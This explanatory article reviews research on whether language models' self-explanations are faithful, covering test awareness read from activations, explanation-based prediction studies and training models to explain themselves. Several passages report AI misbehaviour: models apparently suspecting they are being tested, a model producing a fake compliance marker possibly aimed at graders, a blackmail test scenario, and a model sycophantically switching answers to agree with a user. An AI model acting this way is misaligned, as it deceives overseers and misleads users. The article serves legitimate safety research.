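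Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding and found signs of this awareness in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The low figure for real conversations means that the tool does not report such suspicions everywhere. But tests also read differently from ordinary conversations, so a tool that worked out the text from the activations and classified it as artificial would give similar results whether or not the model suspected anything. Even if the suspicion is real, it may not be why the model behaved well, and the descriptions in CHIVE almost never included claims about cause.

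Editing the prompt helps less here than it did with randomNum. Researchers could make the blackmail scenario more realistic, but that would also change other things about it, any of which might explain a difference in behaviour.

Claims about motive need the same caution. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports a case in which a model produced a fake compliance marker. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to signalling to "potential checkers", which the model's written reasoning did not mention. The article calls this a deliberate attempt to deceive a suspected grader, but a few generated phrases are not enough evidence for that. Anthropic itself tries to confirm what the descriptions suggest with independent methods before fully trusting it.

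### How much a model's own explanation helps

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, doubts that models' explanations of their own answers come from real introspection. These explanations might still help people predict what a model will do, and recent evidence on this is more encouraging.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no judgements, mostly about records such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job, and explained them. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar record that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated

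gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 points of accuracy.

The gains averaged 43% for judgements about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men when the alternative was to swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. Across all the tasks, between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

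*From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that a model may answer the same question differently each time, so a failed prediction does not prove that the explanation was unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this mattered for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the failures but not most of them.

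The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gains fell by only 2 to 4 points. For OpenAI's models, the gain was 36% with their own explanations and 32% with another family's. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack, but most of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

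These results may not apply to people, since the predictors were language models, or to messier tasks. In CHIVE, predictors that saw two Qwen models' explanations for their odd behaviour as well as the conversation did no better than with the conversation alone. A real conversation has far more features that could matter than a patient's record, which has perhaps ten.

### Training models to explain themselves

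Developers could train models to give more informative explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) started with planted hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second language model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state that the hint had influenced its answer, and the researchers trained it on the new version.

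They measured success with the score

√(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified)

so a reader who never suspects a hint scores zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On one set of logic questions, the share of influences detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

The training was meant to make the model's reasoning more honest, not to stop hints from influencing its answers. In one example, a user described eating the last donut after her husband had said he was saving it, and added that she thought this was fine. Before training, the model agreed with her without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would change its answer to match her view, and then agreed with her.

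The method worked much less well beyond this kind of hint. With hints that an answer was wrong, the score for another model rose only from 53% to 57%. With more general changes to the question, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most, training improved predictions by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Training on hints also did not help with the general changes, or vice versa.

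In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change the original model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The copy was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 9% before training. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 58% of the time after the same training. This suggests that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside model cannot get from the same examples. The researchers still want people to check such explanations by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

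*Would this change your answer?* trained two Qwen models more broadly, on roughly 40,000 CHIVE claims each. For each claim, the model read one of its own conversations and said whether a particular edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved on new claims, including claims from a different source of conversations, and on planted hints, which the training did not include. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of the cases where it was not.

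On new claims, the trained models were only about as good as Opus 4.8, which had no special training and only read the conversation. The researchers also found no sign that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had trained on the same claims about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did when both had trained on the same claims about Llama.

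This conflicts with the result of Li and colleagues, who used the same pair of model families. The CHIVE researchers suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it appears only after a model has learned its general habits, which takes more data when the behaviour is more varied. Either way, a practitioner may predict a model's behaviour just as well by asking a different model that has studied it.

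Yes-or-no predictions help only someone who already knows which edit to ask about. The researchers therefore also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words and to name the edits that would change it. These explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors were more accurate when they saw only the conversation. The trained models described specific edits confidently but were often wrong about them.
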